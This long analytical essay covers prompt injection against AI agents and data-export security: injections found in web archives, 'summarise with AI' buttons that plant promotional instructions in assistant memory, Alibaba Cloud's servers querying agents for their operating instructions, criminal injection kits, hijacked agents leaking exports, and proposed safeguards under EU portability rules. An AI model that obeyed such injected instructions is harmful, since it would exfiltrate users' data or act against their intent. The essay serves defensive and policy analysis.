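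The number of malicious prompt injections Google found in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying count, so the rise could mean a few extra pages or thousands. Common Crawl omits private email, most social media and anything behind a login, and it doesn't record whether an agent ever read a page.

A separate study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), confirmed injections on thousands of pages and found that most came from a small set of recurring templates. The number of pages therefore overstates how many people have devised their own attacks.

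Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes a more alarming view in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), which describes injection as "actively weaponized". The team's monitoring found attempts to trigger payments, destroy data and leak sensitive information. One scam advert contained instructions meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, though Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad-review system.

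Unit 42 rates the severity of an injection by the attacker's apparent goal, because defenders have little information about which techniques succeed. A clumsy instruction to destroy data can therefore get the highest rating even if no current agent would follow it. Google emphasised the poor quality of most attempts and Unit 42 their purpose, but neither measured how often agents complied.

Some attackers want money directly. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency. A thief can spend a payment at once but has to sell or use personal data to profit from it, which may be one reason data theft makes up so little of what Google found.

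### Injection by ordinary companies

The clearest count of attempts to alter assistants' memories concerns advertising. Microsoft researchers (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional content in memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as finance, health and legal services.

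The companies typically put the prompt behind a button that offered an AI summary of a page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a message already filled in, which requested the summary but also told the assistant to favour the company in future. The message came from the user's own account, which had permission to change the assistant's memory, but the user had only meant to ask for a summary. Oasis Security's demonstration against Claude used the same kind of link.

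Microsoft counted distinct prompts but did not report how many people clicked, and the number of altered memories is unknown. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported techniques no longer worked on Copilot. But a search of email traffic misses buttons that people encounter only while browsing, so the number of such prompts in circulation is probably well above 50.

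In the examples Microsoft published, people outside research are attempting the first step of the Trojan Hippo attack, planting an instruction in memory for later. None of the examples involved an attempt to extract data. Free tools for making the buttons are available, so a company needs no expertise to plant such an instruction.

In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its servers had sent instructions to customers' AI agents in reply to ordinary requests, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The company used these instructions to ask for details such as the user's login name, email and internet address, and the agent's task and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop sending such prompts.

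The evidence came from one developer, whose agent had been using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. The developer confirmed that the replies came over a connection with a valid certificate for the company's domain, which made a tampered copy of the tool unlikely. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer sent nothing back, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received data from other users.

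A certificate shows which company sent a reply, but not whether the reply's instructions are safe to follow. An agent that ignored strangers' web pages but trusted its user's established suppliers would still have been exposed to this request.

### Criminals' interest and confirmed victims

Criminals have started advertising prompt-injection tools to one another. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes ads on closed forums for software that produces emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Several samples were meant to make an agent send files or financial data to the attacker.

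Proofpoint, an email security company, saw advertisements for these tools and samples of their output but had not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It also doubted that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the sample PDFs as intended. Its researchers suspect that most criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (August 2026) restates Proofpoint's findings and is not a separate observation.

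The security firm CrowdStrike's annual threat report (2026) provides stronger evidence of harm to real organisations. It found that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The attackers used these tools to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency, according to ITPro's *CrowdStrike says AI is officially supercharging cyber attacks*. However, the figure doesn't separate instructions planted in content from those entered by an intruder who already controlled a machine and was using the AI tool to search it.

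Attackers can also use their own AI agents to get personal data. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an investigation by Spain's data protection agency into a breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and accessed personal data. This appears to be conventional hacking carried out by an AI agent rather than prompt injection against a victim's assistant.

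The reports by Google, Microsoft and Proofpoint do not identify anyone whose personal data an attacker stole by prompt injection. Their evidence came from archived web pages, links in email and forum advertisements, which do not record what happened inside people's assistants.

### Bulk export abused without injection

Export tools are valuable to thieves with or without AI. In the cases below, security failed at different points. A secure export depends on identity, permission and intent, and also on delivering the finished data to the right person.

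| Case | What outsiders obtained | Check that failed | Does the lesson apply to a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone deception of Salesforce customers, 2025 | Companies' customer records | Intent | Yes, closely |
| Misuse of Drift's access tokens, 2025 | Customer records, and a chance to find passwords and keys in them | Identity | Partly |
| False GDPR access requests, from 2019 | Personal data held by many kinds of organisation | Identity | Partly |
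| Google Takeout error, 2019 | Strangers' private videos | Delivery | Only in a limited way |

#### Employees who authorised the thief's software

Companies use Salesforce's software to store customer and sales records, and its Data Loader application imports and exports those records in bulk. In 2025, a criminal group called employees of Salesforce's customers, pretended to be IT support, and persuaded them to connect an often modified copy of Data Loader, controlled by the group, to their company's Salesforce account. The group could then query and export the company's data.

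Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Cost of a Call* (2025) found that in every case observed, the thieves manipulated people rather than exploiting a flaw in Salesforce. The employees were genuine and had the authority to approve the connection, but they did not understand what they were approving. A hijacked agent is in much the same position, because it has real authority but acts on a false account of what the user needs. The main difference is the effort required of the attacker, who has to phone employees individually but can put one web page in front of many agents.

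The speed of extraction affected how much the thieves got. In one intrusion, they took data in small pieces and had about 10% of the data when the company noticed and revoked their access. In another, they began with small test queries, then quickly moved to whole tables. These intrusions fit the earlier argument that an interface returning everything at once leaves less time to intervene, though two cases can't establish a rule.

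The group later replaced Data Loader with its own scripts, which did a similar job, so blocking only the original application would not have stopped them. In June 2025, the group also briefly accessed one of Google's Salesforce databases and took business names and contact details, most of which were already public.

#### Tokens from a chat tool

Two months later, another thief exported data from Salesforce customers without telephoning anyone. Many of these companies had connected Salesforce to Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to their records, and the thief obtained those tokens and used them from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google's investigators knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

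*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who systematically exported large volumes of data. The attacker counted the records of several types and then retrieved them, in one example with a limit of 10,000 customer-support cases per query. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other cloud services, which Larsen and colleagues believe were the main goal.

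An archive can be more valuable to a thief than its subject suggests. Customers paste passwords into support requests, and people do the same in conversations with AI assistants, so a thief who took a long chat history could search it for credentials.

Although Drift was an AI product, the thief didn't need to hijack its language model. The thief used the stolen tokens directly, and Salesforce's systems treated whoever held one as Drift. An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to impersonate it this way, because the agent already acts under its own valid token. Standing access is a risk in both cases. Drift's customers had given one outside service continuing permission to read their records, so the theft of its tokens exposed many customers' records at once.

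Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce on 20 August. Eight days later, Google confirmed that the thief had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

#### Requests in someone else's name

Researchers have also obtained personal data by making access requests in another person's name. To test how companies handled such requests for *GDPArrrrr* (2019), James Pavur and Casey Knerr had Pavur write to 150 companies as Knerr, with Knerr's consent, invoking the GDPR's right of access. Of the 83 that held data about Knerr, 24% sent it without verifying who was asking. Another 16% asked for identification that would have been easy to forge, and 39% asked for strong identification. The rest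 ignored the request, wrongly denied holding data, or deleted Knerr's account.

Mariano Di Martino and colleagues ran a similar test in 2019 on 55 organisations in finance, entertainment, retail and other sectors. They impersonated consenting people using forged or publicly available information, and 15 of the organisations gave them full access to those people's data, including financial transactions and location histories. When the team rechecked 40 organisations two years after reporting the problems, 53% of those that had been vulnerable still had not corrected their policies.

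The two samples were not random, so the rates of 24% and 27% can't be applied to companies in general. But the results show that a right meant to give people control of their data can help an impostor when staff check identity poorly.

A hijacked agent is a harder problem because it works from the real user's account, so confirming the user's name or email address would not expose it. Requiring fresh proof that only the user can supply could still stop the export, provided the agent cannot find that proof in data it can read.

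#### Videos delivered to strangers

In February 2020, Google told some users of its Takeout export tool that their private videos might have gone to strangers. For several days in November 2019, a fault had placed videos from Google Photos in the archives of unrelated users. Google said the fault affected less than 0.01% of Photos users who tried to export their data, but did not say how many videos went to the wrong people. Google fixed the fault and asked users who had received faulty archives to delete them and export their data again.

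These users had signed in to their own accounts and were intentionally exporting data they had permission to export. A password prompt or a confirmation screen would not have prevented the error, which occurred while Google was assembling the files. The case shows that a service can verify a request correctly and still lose control of the data afterwards, as also happens when an agent forwards a finished archive. It offers little evidence about how agents are hijacked.

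### Why these thefts are hard to detect

The Salesforce thefts came to light partly because the thieves wanted payment. They or their partners demanded that victims pay in bitcoin within 72 hours, sometimes making the demand several months after the data was taken. Someone who steals a chat history for impersonation or to look for passwords has no reason to contact the victim.

A company that searches its own records for evidence of abuse may find little. ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* that organisations often create tokens and other software credentials and then forget about them. Companies keep limited logs, and few record what normal use of each credential looks like. The credentials also tend to stay valid for a long time without a new login, so security tools that watch for suspicious logins have nothing to examine. Digital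 IT News' *CrowdStrike 2026 Global Threat Report Released* similarly describes intruders who use trusted identities and blend into normal activity.

The Drift thief deleted the query jobs, but the underlying logs remained. Investigators could also list the addresses the requests came from, many of them on the anonymity network Tor. ElAhdan and colleagues recommend looking for unusually large transfers and for changes in the network an integration connects from, since most legitimate integrations run from a small, stable set of addresses.

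A change of network and an unusually large transfer are less useful as signs of a hijacked agent. The agent normally keeps running in the same browser or on the same provider's servers, so the network does not change. A large transfer is a weak warning from an interface designed to return everything, and many people export their data so rarely that they have no usual pattern to compare against. One sample rule from ElAhdan and colleagues raises an alert only when a credential makes at least 50 calls and receives at least 100 megabytes within an hour. Companies are supposed to adjust those numbers, but a rule that depends on many calls is poorly suited to detecting an export that needs only one.

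Different companies may also hold different parts of the evidence. Suppose the assistant from the mortgage example follows the page's hidden instructions and retrieves the user's records from another service. That service logs a valid request from an assistant the user has authorised. The AI provider may have a record of both the page and the request, but someone would still have to show that the page caused the request. The user sees a summary of mortgage rates. Unless one of the three becomes suspicious and asks the others for their records, the theft will look like an ordinary export.

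## The dispute over portability and security

A stolen export can look just like an ordinary one, so a company that wants to catch thefts has to check ordinary requests too. The draft guidelines of October 2025 would limit those checks for gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Regulators worry that gatekeepers will use security as an excuse to keep users from leaving. Critics reply that the limits would help criminals. Most of the argument concerns dishonest companies that ask for data rather than hijacked agents.

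### What gatekeepers may check

Paragraphs 128 to 135 of the draft start from the gatekeeper's duty to keep personal data away from unauthorised recipients. The EDPB and European Commission would require the gatekeeper to authenticate each request by confirming that it comes from the user or a third party the user has authorised. The gatekeeper should keep proof of that authorisation and must transmit the data securely, for example by encrypting it.

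A gatekeeper may also ask third parties who they are, and whether they will send the data to a country outside the European Economic Area that the Commission hasn't recognised as protecting it adequately. It should not go much further:

- It cannot restrict what third parties use the data for.
- It should not ask about their compliance with the GDPR, including past data breaches and legal proceedings.
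- It should not require them to meet its own security standards, or anyone else's, once they have the data.

These limits could affect checks that gatekeepers already make. Google requires developers to explain how they will use data from its Data Portability API, and to pass a security assessment for the most sensitive scopes. Both requirements look hard to reconcile with the draft.

### Users who are already signed in

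Under paragraph 133, a gatekeeper should presume that users are who they claim to be if they are already signed in, or if they sign in while authorising a third party. It can ask for more information if it reasonably doubts a user's identity, but it must be able to justify that doubt.

This presumption is sensible when a person makes the request. A service that lets someone read every message after one login has little reason to demand identity documents before providing a copy. The presumption also stops a gatekeeper from making exports harder than other actions in the account.

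The presumption works less well when an agent operates the browser, because it covers the user's identity but not their intent. The user may have asked only for a summary of mortgage rates, while the instruction to export the data came from hidden text on the page. The account still belongs to the right person, so the gatekeeper has no reason to doubt the user's identity, and the exception covers only doubts about identity.

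Paragraphs 109 to 138, which make up most of the draft's chapter on users' portability rights, do not mention AI agents. A footnote just before them mentions AI, but only as a possible reason services process more data on people's own devices.

A gatekeeper could still cite the draft to justify a stricter check. Paragraph 132 says that a gatekeeper should process only requests from the user or an authorised third party, and a request prompted by instructions on a stranger's web page arguably comes from neither. A regulator could answer that the user chose to let the agent act in the account.

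It is unclear whether a gatekeeper may ask a signed-in user for the password again, as Google sometimes does before a Takeout download. Paragraph 133 does not expressly forbid this, but a company would have to explain why it was checking someone who already counted as authenticated. The final guidelines could resolve this by stating that gatekeepers may confirm a signed-in user's intent.

### Security as a pretext

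The regulators keep these checks narrow because, as they warn in paragraph 6, gatekeepers could "instrumentalize" compliance with the GDPR to make their compliance with the DMA less effective. A gatekeeper often vets companies that compete for its customers. It can always find some risk in sending them data, and it loses nothing by being too cautious.

The draft's section on app stores addresses the same concern more flexibly. If several measures would satisfy the GDPR, the gatekeeper should choose the one that interferes least with the DMA's aims. The portability section instead rules out particular questions and requirements, which is easier to enforce but leaves less room for unusual cases.

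Even honest vetting can be a serious obstacle to portability. When the Data Transfer Initiative (DTI, 2025) announced its own vetting scheme, it gave the example of a start-up that wants to help large families in India share wedding photos. The company could easily spend a couple of years in separate reviews at Apple, Google, Amazon and other services that hold the photos. Each asks for different evidence, and one may approve a company that another rejects. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) also lists a lack of trust between services among the main barriers.

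The wedding-photo company is hypothetical, and neither source shows that a gatekeeper invented a security concern to block a competitor. But a slow review protects an established platform even if no one intended it to.

### The case for more safeguards

The critics have interests of their own. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan, but its consultation response doesn't name its funders. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, which funds it along with more than 85 member companies. CIPL (2025) says its response doesn't represent the views of any individual member.

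DTI receives dues from its partners. Meta is a founding member, and Google has supported it from the beginning. DTI says it is not a trade association and doesn't speak for any partner. It runs a registry of vetted companies, which would become more useful if gatekeepers were free to rely on it.

The sharpest criticism is in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (Barczentewicz, 2025), which describes a hypothetical app that offers to turn someone's old photos into a sentimental video. The user is already signed in to the social network, so they can click "Allow" on its authorisation screen without typing a password. The app then copies years of private messages and photos, and continues to copy new ones. The user might not be reminded of this access for months, and withdrawing permission would not recover the data already taken.

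This is called consent phishing because the attacker tricks the user into granting access, without needing to steal a password. Barczentewicz's example is invented, but thieves did something very similar in 2025 when they phoned Salesforce's customers and persuaded employees to connect a copy of Data Loader. Those attacks show that the danger is realistic, but not how often people would fall for it on a social network.

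Barczentewicz concludes from the example that the draft would forbid gatekeepers to warn users about realistic risks, which overstates the restriction. The draft requires neutral wording and no nudging, but it also directs gatekeepers to warn users that they are responsible for other people's data in an export, and to explain the risks before sending data to some countries. A factual warning about an unfamiliar recipient could probably meet the same standard. A screen designed to make people give up would violate it, but the draft doesn't specify how to distinguish such a screen from an acceptable warning.

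Barczentewicz's other conclusion, that gatekeepers could not exclude known bad actors, is better supported. Paragraphs 128 to 135 do not expressly require a gatekeeper to send data to a company it knows to be criminal, but they do not clearly allow it to refuse. Barczentewicz adds that the draft lets gatekeepers ask for identity details without mentioning whether they may verify the answers.

DTI supports the guidelines' general aim but reaches much the same view on this point. In DTI's *The DMA-GDPR joint guidelines*, Tom Fish welcomes the recognition that gatekeepers need some process for admitting third parties, and agrees with the spirit of the rule against restricting what those parties do with data. But Fish asks what should happen if a third party's purpose is illegal, or if it appears to be a front for criminals or a foreign state. DTI wants the final text to say clearly that gatekeepers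 must block such applicants and may run basic checks to identify them.

Fish also wants gatekeepers to check how a company will obtain users' consent. A reviewer could quickly catch blatant deception by comparing the company's privacy policy with a picture of its consent screen. This check would be more likely to stop Barczentewicz's video app than asking whether its maker had suffered a data breach.

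The regulators defend their ban on asking about past breaches by arguing that a company's record does not necessarily predict its future security. Barczentewicz correctly objects that a record can be useful evidence without being conclusive. But the question would do little to stop criminals, who can set up a new company with no record. It would mostly affect established businesses, and a strict rule could exclude Google itself, whose export tool sent private videos to strangers in 2019.

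CIPL wants companies to have wider powers to check whether a recipient is genuine, shows signs of fraud and has adequate security, and to be required to check when the risk is high enough. It also proposes limiting how long access lasts, for example to a year, to reduce the danger from hijacked accounts and old access tokens.

The Drift thefts support part of that argument, but the thief used Drift's tokens for less than two weeks. An annual limit would have removed tokens that customers had forgotten about but would not have protected those still in regular use.

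#### Search data and private messages

ICLE and CIPL both argue that the draft protects search data better than private messages. Under Article 6(11) of the DMA, a gatekeeper must share anonymised search data with competing search engines. The draft suggests that the Commission could require monitoring and contracts that limit what recipients do with this data, and could let the gatekeeper cut off a company that breaks the rules. It proposes no such contracts for users' exports, which contain identifiable data.

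There is a principled reason to give the gatekeeper more responsibility for search data than for exported messages, although Barczentewicz sees none. People choose who receives the messages they export, but not who receives the searches Google must share. This reason is weaker for friends whose messages appear in someone else's export, and it doesn't apply when a hijacked agent chooses the recipient.

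The regulators have since relied on contracts themselves. In a May 2026 letter, the EDPB accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google click data that it considered highly unique, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*. The regulators could therefore hardly object to the use of contracts for exports if a gatekeeper proposed it, but they might object to the gatekeeper enforcing those contracts against its rivals.

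### The Data Trust Registry

To avoid repeated reviews, DTI vets a company once and lets every platform see the result. Its Data Trust Registry uses five criteria: who the recipient is, which jurisdiction it is in, how it secures data, what it tells users, and how it gets their authorisation. People with experience in security and compliance review each application.

| | Trust Level 1 | Trust Level 2 |
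|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Less sensitive personal data | More sensitive personal data |
| Evidence | Details of the organisation and service, a privacy policy and secure communication | Everything in Level 1, plus an outside security audit, stronger authentication and continued protection |
| Early example | Koodos Labs, which builds tools for managing personal data | Fabric, which supplied a standard outside audit report called SOC 2 |

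A platform can use the registry to check that a company has approval and that the platform is connecting to the real company. This addresses the weakness Barczentewicz identified in asking companies for identity details without verifying them. The registry also makes vetting harder to use as a pretext, because gatekeepers no longer have to judge their rivals. Gatekeepers are still not fully separate from the vetting, since they help fund DTI and Google says it is helping to shape the registry.

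At the end of 2025, DTI was running a pilot with one platform and several smaller organisations. In April 2026, DTI (2026) announced that the pilot had succeeded and opened the registry fully. DTI had aimed for at least ten companies and one platform that used the registry's results. It said it had "far surpassed" the first target, without giving a number, and that Meta had met the second by using the results to grant access to its portability interfaces.

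Several of the registered companies use exported data to protect people. Supermarketer works against online fraud, and Helmit, the German child-safety app, has Level 2 approval. In June, DTI added a badge that approved companies can display on their sites.

These results show that companies will apply and that at least one large platform finds the vetting useful, but not whether the vetting prevents theft. The April announcement gives no figures for rejected applicants or for misuse by approved ones, and a comparison would also require data on how companies outside the registry behaved.

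The registry's checks go beyond what the draft guidelines would let a gatekeeper demand. Meta could probably accept registration as one way to qualify for access, but requiring an outside security audit would conflict with the rule against imposing security standards on recipients.

Other governments seem more comfortable with vetting. The Data Transfer Initiative reports that Australia keeps a register of accredited recipients for its Consumer Data Right, which covers sectors such as banking and energy. In June 2026, the UK government began consulting on a voluntary scheme that could list approved data intermediaries on a public register or let them display a trust mark.

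### Approved agents can still be hijacked

Chris Riley, DTI's executive director, wants to extend this kind of vetting to AI agents. He argues in *Building Trust Infrastructure for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents make personal data flow faster and more easily but don't change the basic structure of that flow. Someone still produces software, the user authorises it to collect data, and the public needs to know who is behind it and how they will treat the data.

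Vetting would help with some of the problems Riley describes. Agents can gain new abilities through add-ons called "skills," and researchers have found that 12% to 20% of the skills in some repositories are intentionally malicious. An agent that installed only skills from approved publishers would avoid many of these.

Vetting third-party recipients could stop a hijacked agent from authorising a direct transfer to a company the attacker runs. But a user downloading their own archive is not a third party, so nobody vets the recipient when an agent requests that archive in a signed-in browser.

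Vetting also does not protect data that an approved agent already has. Suppose the mortgage assistant comes from a registered company whose identity is genuine, whose privacy policy is honest and whose servers have passed an audit. If the user has authorised the assistant to import ten years of messages, it can still leak them by following instructions on a stranger's page. Most of the assistants in the demonstrated thefts came from well-known companies such as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, which would probably pass a check of their identity and policies.

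A built-in agent may never face the check applied to outside recipients. When Gemini uses information that Google already holds, the data stays within the company, so Google has no outside recipient to approve.

In July 2026, DTI reduced the trust problem for both portability and agents to whether the user authorised an action with enough understanding and whether the company's policies and practices are adequate. Asking whether the user authorised the action could cover prompt injection if the user had to approve each sensitive action, but not if the user gave a broad permission weeks earlier, which is how most agents connect to other services.

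A registry could ask agent providers for the results of prompt-injection tests. These would be more relevant than a privacy policy, but attack success rates vary so much with the attacker's skill that it would be difficult to choose a pass mark.

### Whether the two aims conflict

Making data easier to access inevitably makes it easier to steal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Building trust for data portability within the DMA framework*. The article recommends as little friction as possible for users and as much as possible for attackers, even if honest developers bear some of the burden. In *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition*, Bologa (2026) describes a similar conflict between the EU's efforts to open technology markets and its privacy protections.

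How much portability and security conflict depends on the safeguard. The table compares some of the disputed safeguards, and its judgements are inferences from the draft and the cases described earlier.

| Safeguard | Who bears the burden | Effect on a dishonest recipient | Effect on a hijacked agent | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming who recipients are | Recipients | Exposes some impostors | Can block a direct transfer to the attacker | Gatekeepers may ask; verification is unclear |
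| Outside security audit | Recipients, especially small ones | Deters some | Little | Gatekeepers should not require it |
| Password before an export | Users, briefly | Little, since a deceived user will type it | Stops an agent that cannot obtain the password | Unclear for signed-in users |
| Alert when a transfer starts | Almost nobody | Lets the user cut it off | Lets the user cut it off | Apparently allowed |
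| One-year limit on access | Users of long-running services | Limits later losses | Limits later losses | Conflicts with indefinite access |

Vetting mostly burdens businesses, and a shared registry reduces that burden without weakening the checks. An alert takes an honest user a few seconds to read. These safeguards therefore require little trade-off between portability and security, and the main question is who does the work and who pays for it.

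The conflict between portability and security is harder to avoid with a hijacked agent, because a check that interrupts an attacker will also interrupt some users. Typing a password is a minor nuisance for someone who downloads an archive once a year. It matters much more to someone who wants an agent to synchronise two services overnight, because the agent would have to wait until morning for the user's approval.

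### What happens without official exports

Supporters of portability don't want companies to wait until they have solved these problems. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, made this case for AI data in a June 2026 article, *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Portable*. DTI cites the article to argue that companies can do more, particularly to help people import data from other assistants.

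In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) worry that an assistant becomes harder to leave as it learns about someone and becomes more useful. They propose using the Model Context Protocol to give AI applications a standard way to share memories, with security built into the standard as it is in open banking. They suggest penalties for companies that still lock in their users' data.

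As of June 2026, bills in California and Virginia would have required companies to make AI conversation histories portable. Those who write the detailed rules for such laws will face the same choice about signed-in users as EU regulators, but for conversation histories, which agents already search in their ordinary work.

Withdrawing official exports would remove some risk, because an attacker could no longer get a complete, well-organised archive from a single request and a company would have one less interface to defend. But the agents in the demonstrated thefts used their everyday tools, which would work just as well without an export page.

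People who still wanted to move their data would also look for other ways, some of which are worse. DTI describes, for example, how some people switch email providers by giving the new one the password to their old account so that it can copy their messages. The new provider then has every permission the user has, which official interfaces based on OAuth avoid.

DTI doesn't say how many people share passwords in this way, and neither ICLE nor CIPL estimates how many would start if exports disappeared. There is even less evidence about scraping, in which software copies data from pages designed for people. Agents could make scraping more common, since a user can now ask one to open hundreds of old conversations and copy them. That agent would need broad access to the account for much longer than it takes to download an archive, and the service would receive no separate export request that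 could prompt it to ask for a password or send an alert.

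## Safeguards at the export interface

A service can set conditions that must be met before it releases any data. The service's own software enforces them, so they hold even when a web page has fooled the agent making the request. However, each condition protects only the interface it applies to, so a password prompt on the export page doesn't protect old conversations that an assistant can search without a password.

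The table covers nine such controls. The second column shows where the companies described earlier already use them for exports, according to their documentation. The third column is an inference, because the draft guidelines for gatekeepers discuss few of these controls directly. Providers of stand-alone assistants have more freedom, because the GDPR normally gives them a month to answer a portability request.

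| Control | Use for exports today | Likely position under the draft DMA guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Step-up authentication | Google Takeout and Meta | Unclear for users who are already signed in |
| Confirmation on a separate device | None documented | Unclear; the wording would have to be neutral |
| Delivery behind a login | ChatGPT and Claude | Probably allowed for downloads |
| Fixed recipient | Partial: Google's and Meta's direct transfers go only to approved services | Probably allowed if the user picks the recipient |
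| Waiting period | Two days in Google's Advanced Protection Program | Hard to reconcile with real-time access |
| Volume limit | Partial: Google limits how often a service can request a new copy | A cap on total data would conflict with the duty to provide it |
| Separate permissions for one item and for everything | Partial: Google's scopes separate types of data | Encouraged, since users should be able to choose subsets |
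| Short or single-use grants | Google offers one copy, 30 days or 180 days | Allowed as an option, but not as the maximum |
| Logs that name the agent | None documented | Probably allowed; gatekeepers should already keep proof of authorisation |

### Fresh proof that the user is there

Step-up authentication requires users to prove their identity again if they logged in too long ago. This helps when a session stays open for hours and an agent may be working in the account while the user is away. The check takes the user a few seconds. A fingerprint or a physical security key protects better than a password, because a hijacked agent may find a password in the user's email but cannot touch a sensor. But a user who sees a login prompt in the middle of a task may comply without asking what caused it.

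The draft guidelines presume that a signed-in user is genuine, which counts against requiring a fresh login. But DTI interprets the guidelines as accepting robust authentication within each transfer request, which could include a fresh login.

A server that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can confirm that the agent's permission is valid, but the protocol has no standard message for demanding that a person log in again before the agent acts. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), a post by a company that sells login software, gives the example of an agent that received permission to administer a database three hours ago and now asks to delete it.

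MCP has a "step-up authorization flow", but it deals with missing permissions, not with how the user logged in. If an agent's token doesn't cover a request, the server lists the scopes it needs and the client asks the user for them. A different internet standard, RFC 9470, lets a service specify how recent and how strong a login must be, but it is not among the standards that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on. WorkOS warns that developers who confuse the two could make matters worse, because a client that responds to an absent user by requesting wider scopes ends up with more access.

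WorkOS suggests that servers send the user to a web page, require a new login there, and issue a single-use approval that soon expires. The approval should cover only the request the user saw. Otherwise an agent could obtain approval for one photo and use it to export the whole archive. The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the account holder, since an attacker could pass the link to someone else.

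### Confirmations and whether people read them

A login proves that the user is present, but the user may still not know what the agent is doing. A confirmation screen can show them by naming the data and the recipient. It works best on a separate device, because an agent that controls the browser could click "approve" on a screen in that browser. EU rules already require something similar for online payments. Banks must show the customer the amount and the payee, and issue an approval code that fails if either changes.

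For a data export, the user's phone might show a request to send ten years of messages to an unfamiliar company. A user who had only asked for a summary of mortgage rates would have good reason to refuse. This protection requires the user to have the phone at hand, and it is weaker if the agent runs on that same phone.

These safeguards depend on people reading the screen, and tests of other permission screens suggest that most people don't. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions screen when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

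If people read export confirmations no more often than they read app permission lists, and everyone who read one refused a suspicious request, 83% of the thefts that reached the confirmation screen would still succeed. The assumed reading rate is pessimistic, because permission lists appear at every app installation and rarely indicate a problem, whereas an unprompted export request is unusual.

Users have heeded other warnings much more often. Devdatta Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), analyzed data on more than 25 million browser security warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. But they continued past 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, compared with a third of the equivalent warnings in Firefox. Users' responses vary a great deal with the warning's design and the situation.

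These results are one reason to keep confirmations rare. If an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day, its user will probably stop reading the requests, a problem known as confirmation fatigue. A service could let an agent open one old conversation without approval and require it only for requests that cover the whole history.

Neither study tested export requests made by an agent. Researchers could do this directly by giving people an ordinary task, showing them a confirmation that names the wrong recipient, and counting how many approve it. Varying the number of harmless prompts shown beforehand would measure fatigue. Participants should not know that the study concerns security, or they will read more carefully than usual. A readable screen may also not be enough when someone is telling the user what to approve, as a caller did when employees connected a thief's software to Salesforce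 in 2025.

### Where the data goes

OpenAI and Anthropic require a login to download a finished export. This requirement would have helped in cases like the attack on Copilot Cowork, where the agent leaked pre-authenticated links to files. It doesn't stop an agent in the user's signed-in browser from downloading the file and sending it elsewhere. It also means users have to log in one more time. Automatic transfers between servers need a different arrangement because no one is there to log in.

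Fixing the recipient addresses the later step, in which a hijacked agent sends the data to an attacker. The user chooses a destination in advance, such as a particular backup service, and the export interface sends data nowhere else. An agent could still trigger an unwanted transfer, but the archive would go to the user's own backup. Changing the destination should require a fresh login, since otherwise the agent could change it before exporting the data. Users who often try new services would find this annoying.

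Part of the necessary infrastructure already exists. In W3C CCG's *[MINUTES] CCG Weekly 2025-07-22* (2025), the minutes of a web-standards group meeting, DTI's chief technology officer Lisa Dusseault described how the Data Trust Registry identifies recipients by their verified web domains. A platform can save the registry's result for a company for an hour or a day. In the transfer process Dusseault described, the user starts at the new service and logs in to both services.

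A verified domain identifies the company but not the customer account that will receive the data. In the attacks through Anthropic's file-upload service, the data went to a reputable company and the attacker collected it there. If exports are limited to a fixed recipient, that recipient therefore has to be the user's own account at the company.

### Waiting periods and volume limits

A waiting period gives the user time to stop an export they didn't ask for. The service holds the archive for a day or two, notifies the user, identifies the requester and offers a cancel button. This is especially useful when hidden text triggers a request in the middle of another task, because the user may have no other sign of the request.

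The notice should reach the user by a route the agent cannot control. An agent that manages someone's email could delete a warning sent there, but a notification on the user's phone would be harder to hide. Delaying the transfer is harmless for an annual backup but a problem for someone whose new service needs the data now. One compromise is to delay only the first transfer to a new recipient.

Gatekeepers would have difficulty defending a fixed delay on every user's data export. The European Commission and EDPB (2025) quote a recital of the DMA that calls for "effective and immediate access" to data. They also require gatekeepers to protect continuous access against unauthorised processing, which makes it easier to justify delaying a request that looks suspicious.

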